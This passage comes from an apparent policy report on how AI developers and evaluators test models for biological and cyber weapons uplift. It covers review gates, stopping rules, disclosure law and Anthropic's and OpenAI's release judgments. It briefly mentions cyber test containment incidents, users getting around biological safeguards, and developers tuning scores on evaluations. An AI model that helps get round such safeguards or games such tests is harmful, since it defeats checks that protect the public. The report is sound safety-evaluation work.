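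An uplift evaluator could likewise publish a hash of its pass marks before a trial and of its full results afterwards. Nobody could then change either one unnoticed, but the hashes would not show that the results were correct. An evaluator could also publish hashes of several versions and later reveal only the most convenient one. A complete public ledger makes that easier to detect, and Anthropic's keeps withdrawn entries visible. If evaluators published a hash after every test, whatever the result, publishing one would not reveal that the result was bad.

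Commitments would also strengthen the independent statements called for in STREAM. A government institute could confirm that it had read the document with a particular hash and that this document supported the published conclusion. If an investigator asked for the document a year later, the developer could not substitute a milder version.

### What the law requires

Developers of general-purpose AI can use the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They may also show compliance by other means, and enforcement would begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

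Companies that sign this chapter agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The model report summary describes the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. Companies may remove details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU's AI Office receives a fuller report.

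California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. When these developers release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they must describe and justify any redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

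The duty to give a reason addresses one weakness of the Forum's scheme, which is that readers can't tell a commercial secret from a dangerous one. It is weaker than SecureBio's rule because it doesn't require the developer to say whether a removed passage changes the conclusion. The five-year rule lets an investigator compare the public and private versions later, and a hash published with the original report would show whether the developer had since altered the private one.

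## Hazard review and stopping rules across the cases

Redaction rules apply once an evaluation has results. By then, participants have already learned whatever the test taught them and any dangerous documents exist, so a hazard review can only limit who reads those documents. The evaluations described so far differ in who could have objected earlier and in what would have made the evaluators stop.

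### Who could have refused

| Evaluation | Who judged the hazard | When | Who could refuse | What limited or stopped the testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's question tests | SecureBio, with outside consultation on some redactions | While choosing questions and before publishing reports | SecureBio | Its right to change or decline an evaluation |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 trial | OpenAI; an ethics board process covered consent | Before the trial | OpenAI; the ethics board on consent | A cap on participants and a five-hour limit |
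| Novice trial by Zhang and colleagues | The researchers made their own case for publishing | Before publication | The researchers, over publication | They ended one task set early after participants found its questions online |
| Reflection's Beam trial | Reflection and Nemesys Insights | While writing the marking scheme | Reflection, over publication | A five-hour limit |
| Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | An ethics board, a biosafety committee and an advisory board | Before the trial and before publication | All three, within their remits; advisory board's standard not disclosed | A fixed length of eight weeks |
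| Cyber tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI | The testers themselves | AISI before testing, for earlier models; all three after the incidents | The testers | No preset rule in their accounts of the incidents; pauses afterwards |
| Nuclear tests of Claude | The US nuclear agency, NNSA | Before material left the secure environment | NNSA | A year of testing; findings not disclosed |

In most of these cases, the people who judged the hazard also ran the test. Active Site's advisory board, which authorised publication, was only a partial exception because it had also advised on the design.

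Most of the human trials ended at a set time limit or number of participants, whatever the results were. One task set in the trial by Zhang and colleagues ended early because of a discovery about the quality of the evidence, the only stop in the table with that cause. The cyber pauses of 2026 followed accidents. SecureBio's right to decline comes closest to a general power of refusal. It applies when the protections against harmful use of SecureBio's testing are inadequate, but SecureBio's published principles don't define "inadequate".

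Published guidance on staged uplift evaluation is spread across several documents. The Frontier Model Forum has separate documents on its taxonomy of evaluations, reporting tiers, biosafety thresholds and third-party assessments. The STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues covers how developers report chemical and biological question tests. SecureBio's principles combine review with disclosure but don't rank tests by realism. Vaccaro and colleagues propose an independent review of methods and a trigger for starting human trials. An evaluator using these documents still has to decide how a result in one tier leads to a review, and how that review determines who sees which information.

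### Three review gates

A combined protocol would need at least three review gates. At the first, before the design is fixed, reviewers can still change the test itself. Replacing a dangerous task with a stand-in may cost a few days at this stage, but after recruitment it could cost the whole trial. The reviewers should ask:

- Which decision will the result inform, and which results would change it?
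- Could a harmless task answer the question well enough?
- What will participants know when they leave, and who outside the test could it harm?
- Which findings will end the test, and what will each class of reader receive?

A panel should conduct a new review each time the evaluators want to move to a more realistic test, because approval of a set of exam questions does not cover a later laboratory trial. The panel needs to know whether the last test left the decision open, whether the next one has enough participants to settle it, and what new hazard it would add. Someone also has to check the containment against the current model, which AISI did too late for its tests with internet access.

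The last gate comes before anyone outside the team receives the results. The reviewers identify who needs the results to make a decision and choose the least revealing output that each of them can use. They also consider whether an omission from the report would itself reveal the withheld information, and whether the owners of any vulnerable system have had time to repair it. At least one reviewer should not have helped design the trial, because those who planned it have a reason to want it published.

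Three gates would be too slow if a panel had to start over with every model. METR notes that developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. A panel could instead approve one test protocol for a series of models. It would have to meet again if a model crossed a stated capability level or if the evaluators wanted to change the tools, participants or level of realism.

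### What existing bodies cover

American ethics boards work under the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with human participants. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board can approve a project, require changes or refuse it. It can also suspend a project later if participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

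The rule's instructions for weighing risks and benefits suit uplift trials badly. The board counts the importance of the expected knowledge as a benefit, but when assessing risks it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board can therefore credit a written-plan trial for informing governments about AI, but should not consider the risk that an attacker might later use what the trial produced.

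*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by the federal advisory committee SACHRP, recommends that ethics boards identify and reduce risks to bystanders, meaning people who are exposed to the research without being participants. This would help in a laboratory trial whose participants could infect their families, but it would have done little for Hugging Face, because a test without human participants would not normally go to an ethics board.

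Biosafety committees deal with laboratory accidents. In the United States, their current rules come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Institutions must report significant accidents within 30 days and some exposures to dangerous organisms immediately. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a broader policy that would also cover toxins and unmodified organisms that cause human disease. Comments closed on 19 October. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the current rules will apply until at least April 2027.

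The draft would make harmless stand-in trials easier to approve. NIH's (2026) comparison of the two sets of rules shows that, under the draft, a single committee member could approve some low-risk work for the whole committee, including work with well-characterised cell lines and certain viral vectors that cannot reproduce. Much of Active Site's trial would probably qualify. This makes sense for laboratory safety, but a biosafety approval provides little information about information hazards. Neither set of rules is designed to assess the trial's record of conversations with the models, which was probably its most sensitive product.

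In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research, meaning research that could serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The new policy is based on risk rather than lists. It prohibits federal funding for research with a biological agent if the research has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, and the consequences for society could be serious. Those consequences can include an information hazard, so reviewers may weigh something that ethics boards are supposed to leave aside under the Common Rule.

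Few uplift evaluations would come under the prohibition, though. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Question tests and most written-plan trials are therefore exempt, as are laboratory trials with harmless organisms. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy alludes to the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous biology. Instead, a White House office will convene a group to monitor the field.

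The new policy was in force in late 2026, but much of the guidance and review structure it requires was due later. Agencies had until 18 October to set up a national review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, which have until 16 January 2027 to form their own review committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, still describes implementation as ongoing. Until the guidance and review mechanisms exist, a 2025 executive order suspends federally funded research that might produce one of the seven outcomes.

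All these rules depend heavily on federal funding. The Congressional Research Service says that the United States has no single biosafety and biosecurity law, and that enforceable penalties exist only under a programme for certain listed agents and toxins. The July policy strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent procedures, but an AI developer that pays for its own tests has no general duty to do so. A separate policy of 5 November on screening DNA orders places duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers.

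Evaluators could still borrow several features. Under the Common Rule, an institution's officials may block a project that the ethics board has approved, but they cannot approve one that the board has refused. A developer could likewise keep the power to stop any test but give up the power to run one that a hazard panel has refused. The July policy also lets the national body audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous. An AI hazard panel could similarly audit a share of the tests that evaluators classed as too harmless to need review, since it can't find their misjudgments if it sees only the cases they refer.

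### Four grounds for stopping

Evaluators can have four different reasons to stop, and each calls for a different response.

**The decision is already settled.** No plausible result of the next test would change what the developer or government does. The decision has to be specific, because evidence may show that a model on the developer's own servers needs filters yet leave open whether the developer can release its weights.

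**The test cannot measure uplift.** The test questions may have leaked, the task may be so easy that almost everyone succeeds, or there may be too few participants. Evaluators should repair or replace the test, because finishing it as it stands would expose people to the hazard for little evidence.

A test may produce something dangerous, or be about to, without anything escaping. For example, a participant may write an unexpectedly good plan. The evaluators then secure the material and pause that part of the work while the panel decides whether to continue.

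Testing should stop at once if containment fails, meaning that a model, person, file or sample has crossed a boundary the test depended on. It should stop before anyone has established whether the breach did any harm, because the proof would come from people who had already been hurt.

The July policy on biological research imposes similar duties. If a project might have become dangerous as the policy defines it, the lead researcher must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. A similar duty at OpenAI would have made the managers handling the July 2026 incident much less likely to misjudge what staff had seen in May.

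### What clinical trials do

Clinical trials often have a data monitoring committee, a group of experts that examines the results as they come in. *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hall Render, explains that the committee recommends to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. American regulations rarely require such a committee. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published new guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, in February 2024, but it was still marked as a draft in July 2026.

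Three of the grounds closely resemble ones in that guidance. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* describes a charter that sets rules in advance for ending enrolment because a treatment works or because the trial is unlikely to show a benefit (futility). The committee also watches for harm, and the statistical threshold for stopping is usually lower for harm than for benefit. A containment failure has no obvious counterpart among these rules and is more like a laboratory accident, which a biosafety committee would handle.

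A drug company may stop a trial for futility when the drug seems not to work, because it gains little by continuing. In an uplift trial, a small effect is no reason to stop, because the evaluator may want to show with a precise estimate that the AI model does not help. Stopping an uplift trial for futility makes sense when its final margin of error will be too wide to inform the decision.

Active Site's trial illustrates the difference. The planners' assumptions implied that about 45 people would complete the core tasks, but only nine did. A monitor could have tracked the combined total without knowing which group was ahead, and warned that the trial would not be able to detect a doubling. But ending the trial would have been a mistake, because the finished trial still gave strong evidence against the large gain that forecasters had expected. Recruiting more people or allowing more time would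 have been better, if the laboratory had room.

Benefit and harm are also harder to separate in an uplift trial than in medicine, because a large gain can both settle the decision and show that participants are producing hazardous work. When the tasks are dangerous, the monitor should therefore act on weaker evidence of a large gain than a scientist would need to announce one.

Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If AI makes no difference and the monitor tests for a gain at the usual 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Using a level of about 1.6% each time brings the overall chance back to 5%, but makes a real effect slower to detect. The charter should set the level before the trial starts. It should also keep the interim comparison from the people running the trial, who might otherwise treat the groups differently.

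A monitoring committee only advises, and the sponsor decides. This arrangement is a poor model for a containment failure, where whoever notices the problem needs the authority to stop the test.

### Stopping once the evidence justifies safeguards

If a cheap test already justifies safeguards, why run a more dangerous one? Suppose evaluators think there is a probability $p$ that a model gives dangerous uplift. They could run a trial that detects such uplift with probability $s$ and gives a false alarm with probability $f$. If the trial finds nothing, the probability becomes

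$$p_{\text{after}} = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With $p$ at 20%, $s$ at 80% and $f$ at 5%, a reassuring result lowers the probability of dangerous uplift to 5%. That is still above the 1% threshold from the earlier example, in which a wrong release did 99 times as much harm as a wrong restriction, so the developer would keep the safeguards whatever the trial found. A reassuring result could justify removing them only if the trial detected dangerous uplift more than 96% of the time. With 36% power, the power Active Site had to detect an odds ratio of 2, a reassuring result would lower the probability only to about 14%.

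The argument depends heavily on the ratio of harms. If a wrong release is only nine times as bad as a wrong restriction, the threshold is 10%, and a reassuring result from the trial with 80% power would justify removing the safeguards. People may disagree about whether to run another trial because they disagree about this ratio.

METR recommends developing safeguards early because they take months to build, and a company that waits for a trial to show an urgent need may have to rush them or delay a release. Using safeguards early also lets developers reduce false refusals, because customers report them. METR proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check whether cheaper tests are giving the right answer, but only for releases that a developer can largely reverse. An open-weight release can't be reversed, so its developer has to settle that question beforehand.

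The main objection is that early safeguards burden people who have done nothing wrong. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will sometimes block a vaccine researcher. The Congressional Research Service mentions a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described users who had got around its biological safeguards. Anthropic called them "working scientists" and did not claim that they intended harm. This is weak evidence that safeguards get in the way of legitimate work, because the safeguards included restrictions on access from certain regions.

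The early evidence may also be misleading, as the gap between models' written scores and Active Site's laboratory results suggests. A developer that had imposed strict filters because of the written scores might have been restricting researchers for little gain in safety, and it would not have discovered this if it had then stopped testing.

That is a good reason to keep testing, but not to use more dangerous tasks. The developer can introduce the safeguards and keep testing with stand-ins to learn whether the safeguards are broader than necessary. Suppose they cost legitimate researchers $1 million a month in lost work, and a $3.7 million trial has a 30% chance of showing that the developer can remove them. On average, the trial would pay for itself in a little over a year. But a stand-in may be a poor guide to the dangerous task, so after a reassuring result the developer should first narrow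 the safeguards for the skills the trial tested, rather than remove them all.

### An invented evaluation

The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, combines the gates and the stopping rules. A developer plans to offer a new model on its own servers. The threat model is a novice who has taken one college biology course and can use a teaching laboratory. A hazard panel with no financial tie to the developer reviews each stage.

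| Stage | Question | Threshold set in advance | Reviewer | Output | Result and next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert interviews | Could written advice remove an obstacle for this novice? | Continue if at least 5 of 8 experts say yes | Panel, before the design is fixed | Outline of the threat model | 6 say yes: continue |
| Question test, without safeguards | Does the model have the relevant knowledge? | Stop if it scores below the experts' 24% on both shared and held-out questions | Panel | Overall scores, settings and refusal rate | 51% and 49%: add filters and continue with harmless tasks |
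| Written plans for a harmless project, 60 people per group | Do novices plan better with the model than with the internet alone? | Remove the filters if the whole 95% interval for the gain is below 15 points; keep them if the best estimate is 15 or more; otherwise recruit more people | Panel and ethics board | Success rate in each group | 45% against 20%: keep the filters |
| Laboratory stand-ins, 150 people per group | Does the gain carry over to bench work? | Narrow the filters only if the whole interval is below 10 points | Panel, ethics board and biosafety committee | Success rates and interval | 12% against 6%: keep the filters as they are |
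| Laboratory work with a dangerous organism | Would the gain be the same for a real threat? | None | Panel | The refusal and its reason | Not run |

The high scores on the question test can't show that the model helps novices, but they rule out the easiest argument that it doesn't. The developer therefore adds filters immediately and uses the later stages to decide whether it can relax them. The written-plan trial shows a gain of 25 points, with an interval from about 9 to 41. This estimate is too imprecise to establish how much the model helps, but it is precise enough to decide whether to relax the filters.

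Halfway through that trial, a grader notices that one plan for the harmless project contains a shortcut that would also work for a dangerous one. Nothing has leaked, but the panel pauses the grading, restricts the plan to two readers and removes that part of the task. It tells the public that it dropped one item for safety reasons and that the change does not affect the conclusion.

Before approving the laboratory trial, the panel checks whether it has enough participants to answer its question. If 6% of people succeed without AI and the model gives no help, a trial with 150 people in each group has about a nine in ten chance of meeting the standard for narrowing the filters. With 75 in each group, the chance is only about two in three. The panel insists on the larger trial despite its higher cost because the tasks are harmless and adding participants adds little danger.

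In the third week, someone outside the laboratory uses a participant's login to reach the unfiltered version of the model, and the staff member who notices ends every session at once. The participant had lent the password to a friend who wanted help with an essay, so the breach was trivial, but nobody knew that at the time. Testing restarts two days later, after the panel accepts the explanation and the developer ties each login to a device in the laboratory.

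The trial finds a gain of 6 points, with a confidence interval from just below zero to about 12. The developer had agreed beforehand to narrow the filters only if the trial ruled out a gain of 10 points. The interval includes 10, so the filters stay as they are, even though the developer could truthfully report in a press release that the model had no statistically significant effect.

Some of the evaluators then propose a small trial with a dangerous organism, arguing that stand-ins may be misleading. The panel refuses because a larger gain would only confirm the need for filters already in place, and a trial small enough to be tolerable could not rule out a gain of 10 points. The trial would also teach hazardous work to people who did not know how to do it. The panel publishes its refusal and the reasons, so that nobody assumes the trial was run and its result suppressed.

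## Combining the tiers in a release decision: Claude Opus 5.5

Before releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, Anthropic had to judge how much the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and decide how much biology to block for ordinary users. The developer in the invented evaluation fixed a threshold for each stage and based its decisions on the results. Anthropic had thresholds for some of its question tests, but for its hardest judgement it relied on experts' opinions, small team exercises and a comparison with an earlier model.

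Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, according to the *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new ones.

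### Anthropic's earlier trials

The decision follows a pattern that began with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic released that model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that included filters against help with certain weapons-related tasks. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls this a precaution. The company could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people who have basic scientific training, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models covers evidence ranging from knowledge questions to expert probing and a written-plan trial.

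In the written-plan trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans and counted critical failures. People with Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet-only group and had substantially fewer critical failures. The failure count is useful alongside the score because a plan can earn high marks on most steps and still fail at one.

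Anthropic also ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people followed basic biology protocols with or without Claude. The pilot found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, and Anthropic suggested that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many believed. Active Site's larger trial, with harder tasks, gave that idea little support, so the pilot's protocols were probably too easy to reveal the obstacle.

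In April 2026, Anthropic ran two more written-plan trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. According to *RSP Evaluations*, the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adopted that February puts less emphasis on whether a test rules a capability in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk.

### The evidence from Mythos 5.1

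Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests, so much of the reasoning goes back to that model. Anthropic had released it three weeks earlier in two versions, Fable 5.1 for the general public and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair gives these results for the automated tests related to known weapons:

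| Test | Result Anthropic set as its threshold | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 on each | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA orders that evade companies' checks | All 5 criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | All 5 criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens |

These thresholds do little to distinguish current models. The strongest models passed the experts' average on VCT long ago, and small gaps above it may come from the software that runs the test. When Anthropic recently updated that software, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. The two models swapped places although neither had changed, so a gap of three or four points on VCT should carry almost no weight in a release decision. Anthropic intends to drop the DNA test because its marking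 can reject designs that would work and accept ones that would fail.

For CB-2, Anthropic used two automated tests developed with Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model analyses and designs RNA sequences, and its performance is compared with that of 57 skilled human participants. In the other, it predicts which altered shells of a harmless virus would still work. But the outside reviewers at MCNAIR point out that the CB-2 judgement rests mostly on exercises with people, and that the newest automated test they knew of dated from May.

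In the first of these exercises, specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given a Claude model a 4.

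Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, ran a second exercise with the harmless goal of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Five PhD biologists each worked with a language-model specialist for 16 hours. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The teams with a plant disease expert scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure.

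Five teams are too few to support firm conclusions. Even if both expert teams had beaten all three generalist teams, that result would happen by chance 10% of the time, since there are ten possible pairs for the top two places. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. That points towards CB-2, which is about replacing scarce experts, although the experts in the exercise were not world-leading.

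In a third exercise, Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. Reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the protocols and practical planning. The fellows found they needed their own expertise to get useful answers from the model.

None of the three exercises had a group working without the model, so they do not measure uplift in the sense used in this report. Seven of the nine participants who rated the crop-disease task thought it impossible without the model, but nobody tested whether they were right.

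### Two burdens of proof

Anthropic treats doubt differently at the two thresholds. It says it cannot tell with full confidence whether a model has CB-1 capabilities, so it assumes that the model does. When in doubt about CB-2, it assumes that the model falls short. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

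The reasons given for keeping Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 were that it rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, overstated what its designs could do, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch, such as estimates wrong by a factor of ten. These reasons are sensible, since a team that needs an expert to check the model's work has not replaced the expert. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of these weaknesses.

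However, participants in these exercises generally used an earlier version of the model, trained without the usual refusals. Anthropic says some of the weaknesses may be more pronounced in that version. If so, part of the evidence for ruling out CB-2 comes from how Anthropic prepared the model for testing, and a determined attacker with a better version might not face the same problems. This matters more for CB-2 than for CB-1, because wrongly ruling it out could expose the world to weapons that have no defence.

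The safeguards Anthropic chose make a possible misclassification less serious. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These are broader than CB-1 protections alone and also restrict some legitimate research that could be misused. Anthropic was therefore more cautious in its safeguards than in its classification, which is reasonable when the classification is uncertain. If Anthropic also stated how likely it thinks CB-2 capabilities are, readers could judge whether the extra safeguards match that uncertainty.

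### Comparing each model with the last

A decision based on a comparison with the previous model is only as reliable as the decision about that model. Anthropic had judged Opus 5 in July partly by comparing it with Mythos 5, about which it had already been unsure. It then found modest gains in Mythos 5.1 over both, and only small differences between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A series of such comparisons can hide a gradual rise in capability, as with the choice of baseline in Reflection's trial. Anthropic also updated its threshold for novel weapons in its August *Risk Report* (2026), so it may not have applied quite the same standard before and after that report.

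In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the logic of these comparisons but points out an inconsistency in the safeguards. Opus 5 had narrower biological protections than Fable 5, although Anthropic considered the models similarly capable. Mowshowitz asks why Fable 5 needed the wider filters if Opus 5 did not. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the wider filters, which removes the inconsistency for the newer model but does not answer his question.

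In the November team exercise for the next model, Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic again concluded that its model, Mythos 5.2, was below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed but raised a more serious objection, that nobody outside the company knows what number would have changed its conclusion.

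He is right to ask for one. The time estimates are graders' guesses, and they are comparable only if the tasks were equally hard, so no single figure should decide the matter. But Anthropic could state in advance which weaknesses have to disappear and how it would check that they had. For example, it could measure how often generalists miss serious mistakes in the model's advice, and set the miss rate at which it would reconsider. It would then have a result that could count against it, rather than a general impression.

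### What outsiders could check

Anthropic published the rating scales, the individual experts' ratings and the automated test scores, but withheld the catastrophic scenarios and the fellows' designs. This division is sensible for showing how the experts rated the model, but readers need more to check the CB-2 judgement, which depends on how serious the mistakes in the withheld documents were. Having outsiders regrade those documents, as suggested for Reflection's plans, would help.

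Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as external evaluators. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to the model and examined whether it would greatly accelerate AI research, but did not cover biology. METR says its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It drafted the summary of its findings, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved it. Readers who see METR's name in the announcement could easily assume that its evaluation was broader than it was.

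MCNAIR recommends that Anthropic work with third parties on new CB-2 tests, run larger exercises with people and commission independent risk assessments. Larger exercises would help most, because the central question is whether a team can do without its scarcest expert. Even with better automated tests, the answer would still depend on five teams in one exercise.

### OpenAI's cheap tests and deep dives

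OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework separates cheap tests from expensive ones more formally, calling them "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives". Scalable evaluations are automated tests that OpenAI can repeat on each model. It sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold. Deep dives gather further evidence on whether the model has reached it, and can include expert red-teaming, outside evaluations and laboratory studies.

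OpenAI uses the less laborious tests to decide when more laborious work is needed, and a high score is the reason to investigate further. Anthropic, by contrast, may omit laborious methods such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. A model's resemblance to an earlier one can therefore be the reason Anthropic does not investigate further.

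Anthropic's rule saves money and avoids exposing more people to hazardous tasks, but it fails if the first model in the series was misjudged. The problem with OpenAI's rule is that strong models now pass most of the cheap tests, so the results no longer help to decide which model deserves a trial.

The two companies have reached similar positions. OpenAI found that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology, met its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability but not its "Critical" one. These thresholds correspond broadly to CB-1 and CB-2.

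### How far a null result should move belief

Developers deciding on a release also have to weigh trials of other models, such as Active Site's. A null result, meaning no statistically significant difference, should lower the estimated probability of an effect. The formula given earlier for a reassuring result is easier to apply when written with odds, where $s$ is again the trial's power and $f$ its false-positive rate:

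$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a large effect, of a size that the trial had 73% power to detect. With a 5% false-positive rate, a null result multiplies the odds by about 0.28, and the probability falls to about 7%. Suppose the official also thinks there is a 50% chance of a smaller effect, for which the trial had only 36% power. A null result then multiplies the odds by about 0.67, and the probability falls only to about 40%. The same trial should greatly reduce the fear of a large effect and leave the fear of a smaller one almost as it was. (Both starting probabilities are invented.)

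If the trials were independent, three null results at 36% power would together be about as strong evidence against uplift as one null result at 73% power. Three trials that used the same unsuitable task would each miss any uplift that the task couldn't detect.

Calling a result null also leaves out information. Active Site's trial had a null result, with four successes with AI and five without, but twelve against five would have been null too. Given nine successes in all, a split of four to five is about six times as likely if AI makes no difference as it is if AI triples the odds of success. Using the actual count, the official's 20% for a tripling of the odds falls to about 4% rather than 7%, and the 50% for a doubling falls to about 30% rather than 40%. The AI group's lead in cell culture is a reason to lower both figures by less.

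A null result also goes out of date. If there is an even chance that a trial of mid-2025 models has no bearing on Opus 5.5, the 20% figure falls only to about 13%, rather than to 7%. A reader of SecureBio's essay on the evidence hierarchy pointed out that positive results last longer. Once one model has been shown to give dangerous help, its more capable successors presumably can too, and the question becomes whether their safeguards hold.

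### Correlates of uplift

SecureBio uses the term "correlates of uplift" for cheap tests that a few laboratory trials show are trustworthy. The name comes from the correlates of protection in vaccine research, which are easily measured signs of immunity, such as antibody levels, that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine will work.

Researchers would check whether benchmarks predict participants' mistakes and write new questions for mistakes that no test covers. They would also compare the gap between two models' test scores with the gap in laboratory success. Before releasing each new model, a developer can run the tests that match the laboratory results, at roughly a tenth of the cost of a trial or less.

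Few models will ever have trial results, so a benchmark can match their order by luck. Suppose researchers have results for three models and compare them with ten unrelated benchmarks. Each benchmark has a 1 in 6 chance of ranking the models in the right order, so at least one of the ten will do so about 84% of the time. With five models, that chance falls to about 8%.

Newer models tend to do better on all benchmarks, so nearly every benchmark would put the models in the right order, including those that have nothing to do with laboratory work. Comparing steps within a trial is more promising than comparing models. In Active Site's trial, AI appeared to help participants more with cell culture than with cloning, and a useful set of tests should show the same difference. SecureBio and RAND have made a start by analyzing the trial's conversations.

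Even a correlate that has worked for several models can stop working. Developers have a reason to do well on any test that affects a release, and they may improve the score without changing the underlying ability. SecureBio also warns of sudden jumps. Coding agents became widely useful soon after they were good enough for much real software work, and a steady rise in test scores would not have predicted when. If laboratory help has a similar threshold, trials of weaker models will not reveal it.

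### Trials twice a year

METR wants laboratory trials about twice a year. Each would cover several models, and the trials might become more frequent later. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. If regulators needed constant evidence, a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as developers released new models.

Two trials a year is still slow compared with the pace of releases. From late May to November 2026, Anthropic alone released Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. A model that just missed one trial would wait up to six months for the next, which would then take two more months to run. After its trial, Active Site took almost six months to publish. At that speed, the public could wait more than a year for a result on a model its developer had already replaced, although the developer might see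 the figures much sooner.

METR accepts some delay because it assumes a developer can tighten safeguards after release. A few months of higher risk may then be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the harm possible in those months is too great.

Opus 5.5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls or can update, so the assumption largely holds. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed a model's safeguards after release. In August, it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because too many harmless requests had triggered them, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic could tighten the filters in the same way, but it could not recall answers that users had already saved, so even this kind of release is only partly reversible.

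If a trial finds a danger six months after the release of an open-weight model such as Beam or Kimi K3, governments can be warned, but the developer can't restore the safeguards. The developer could first offer the model only on its own servers, run the trial there and publish the weights afterwards. The participants would need a version retrained to refuse as little as possible, because some users will make one once the weights are public. This would delay the weights by several months, and a competitor may release a similar model without any trial in that time.

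### Do trials understate the risk or overstate it?

METR, which helped run Active Site's trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials underestimate or overestimate AI's effect outside them. They might underestimate it because users and tools may improve after a trial ends, and an attacker could keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

The argument for overestimation is strongest for written plans, which Anthropic calls imperfect proxies. Laboratory trials test hands-on skill, but they supply the room, equipment and materials. A person starting without these could fail before the model's advice made any difference.

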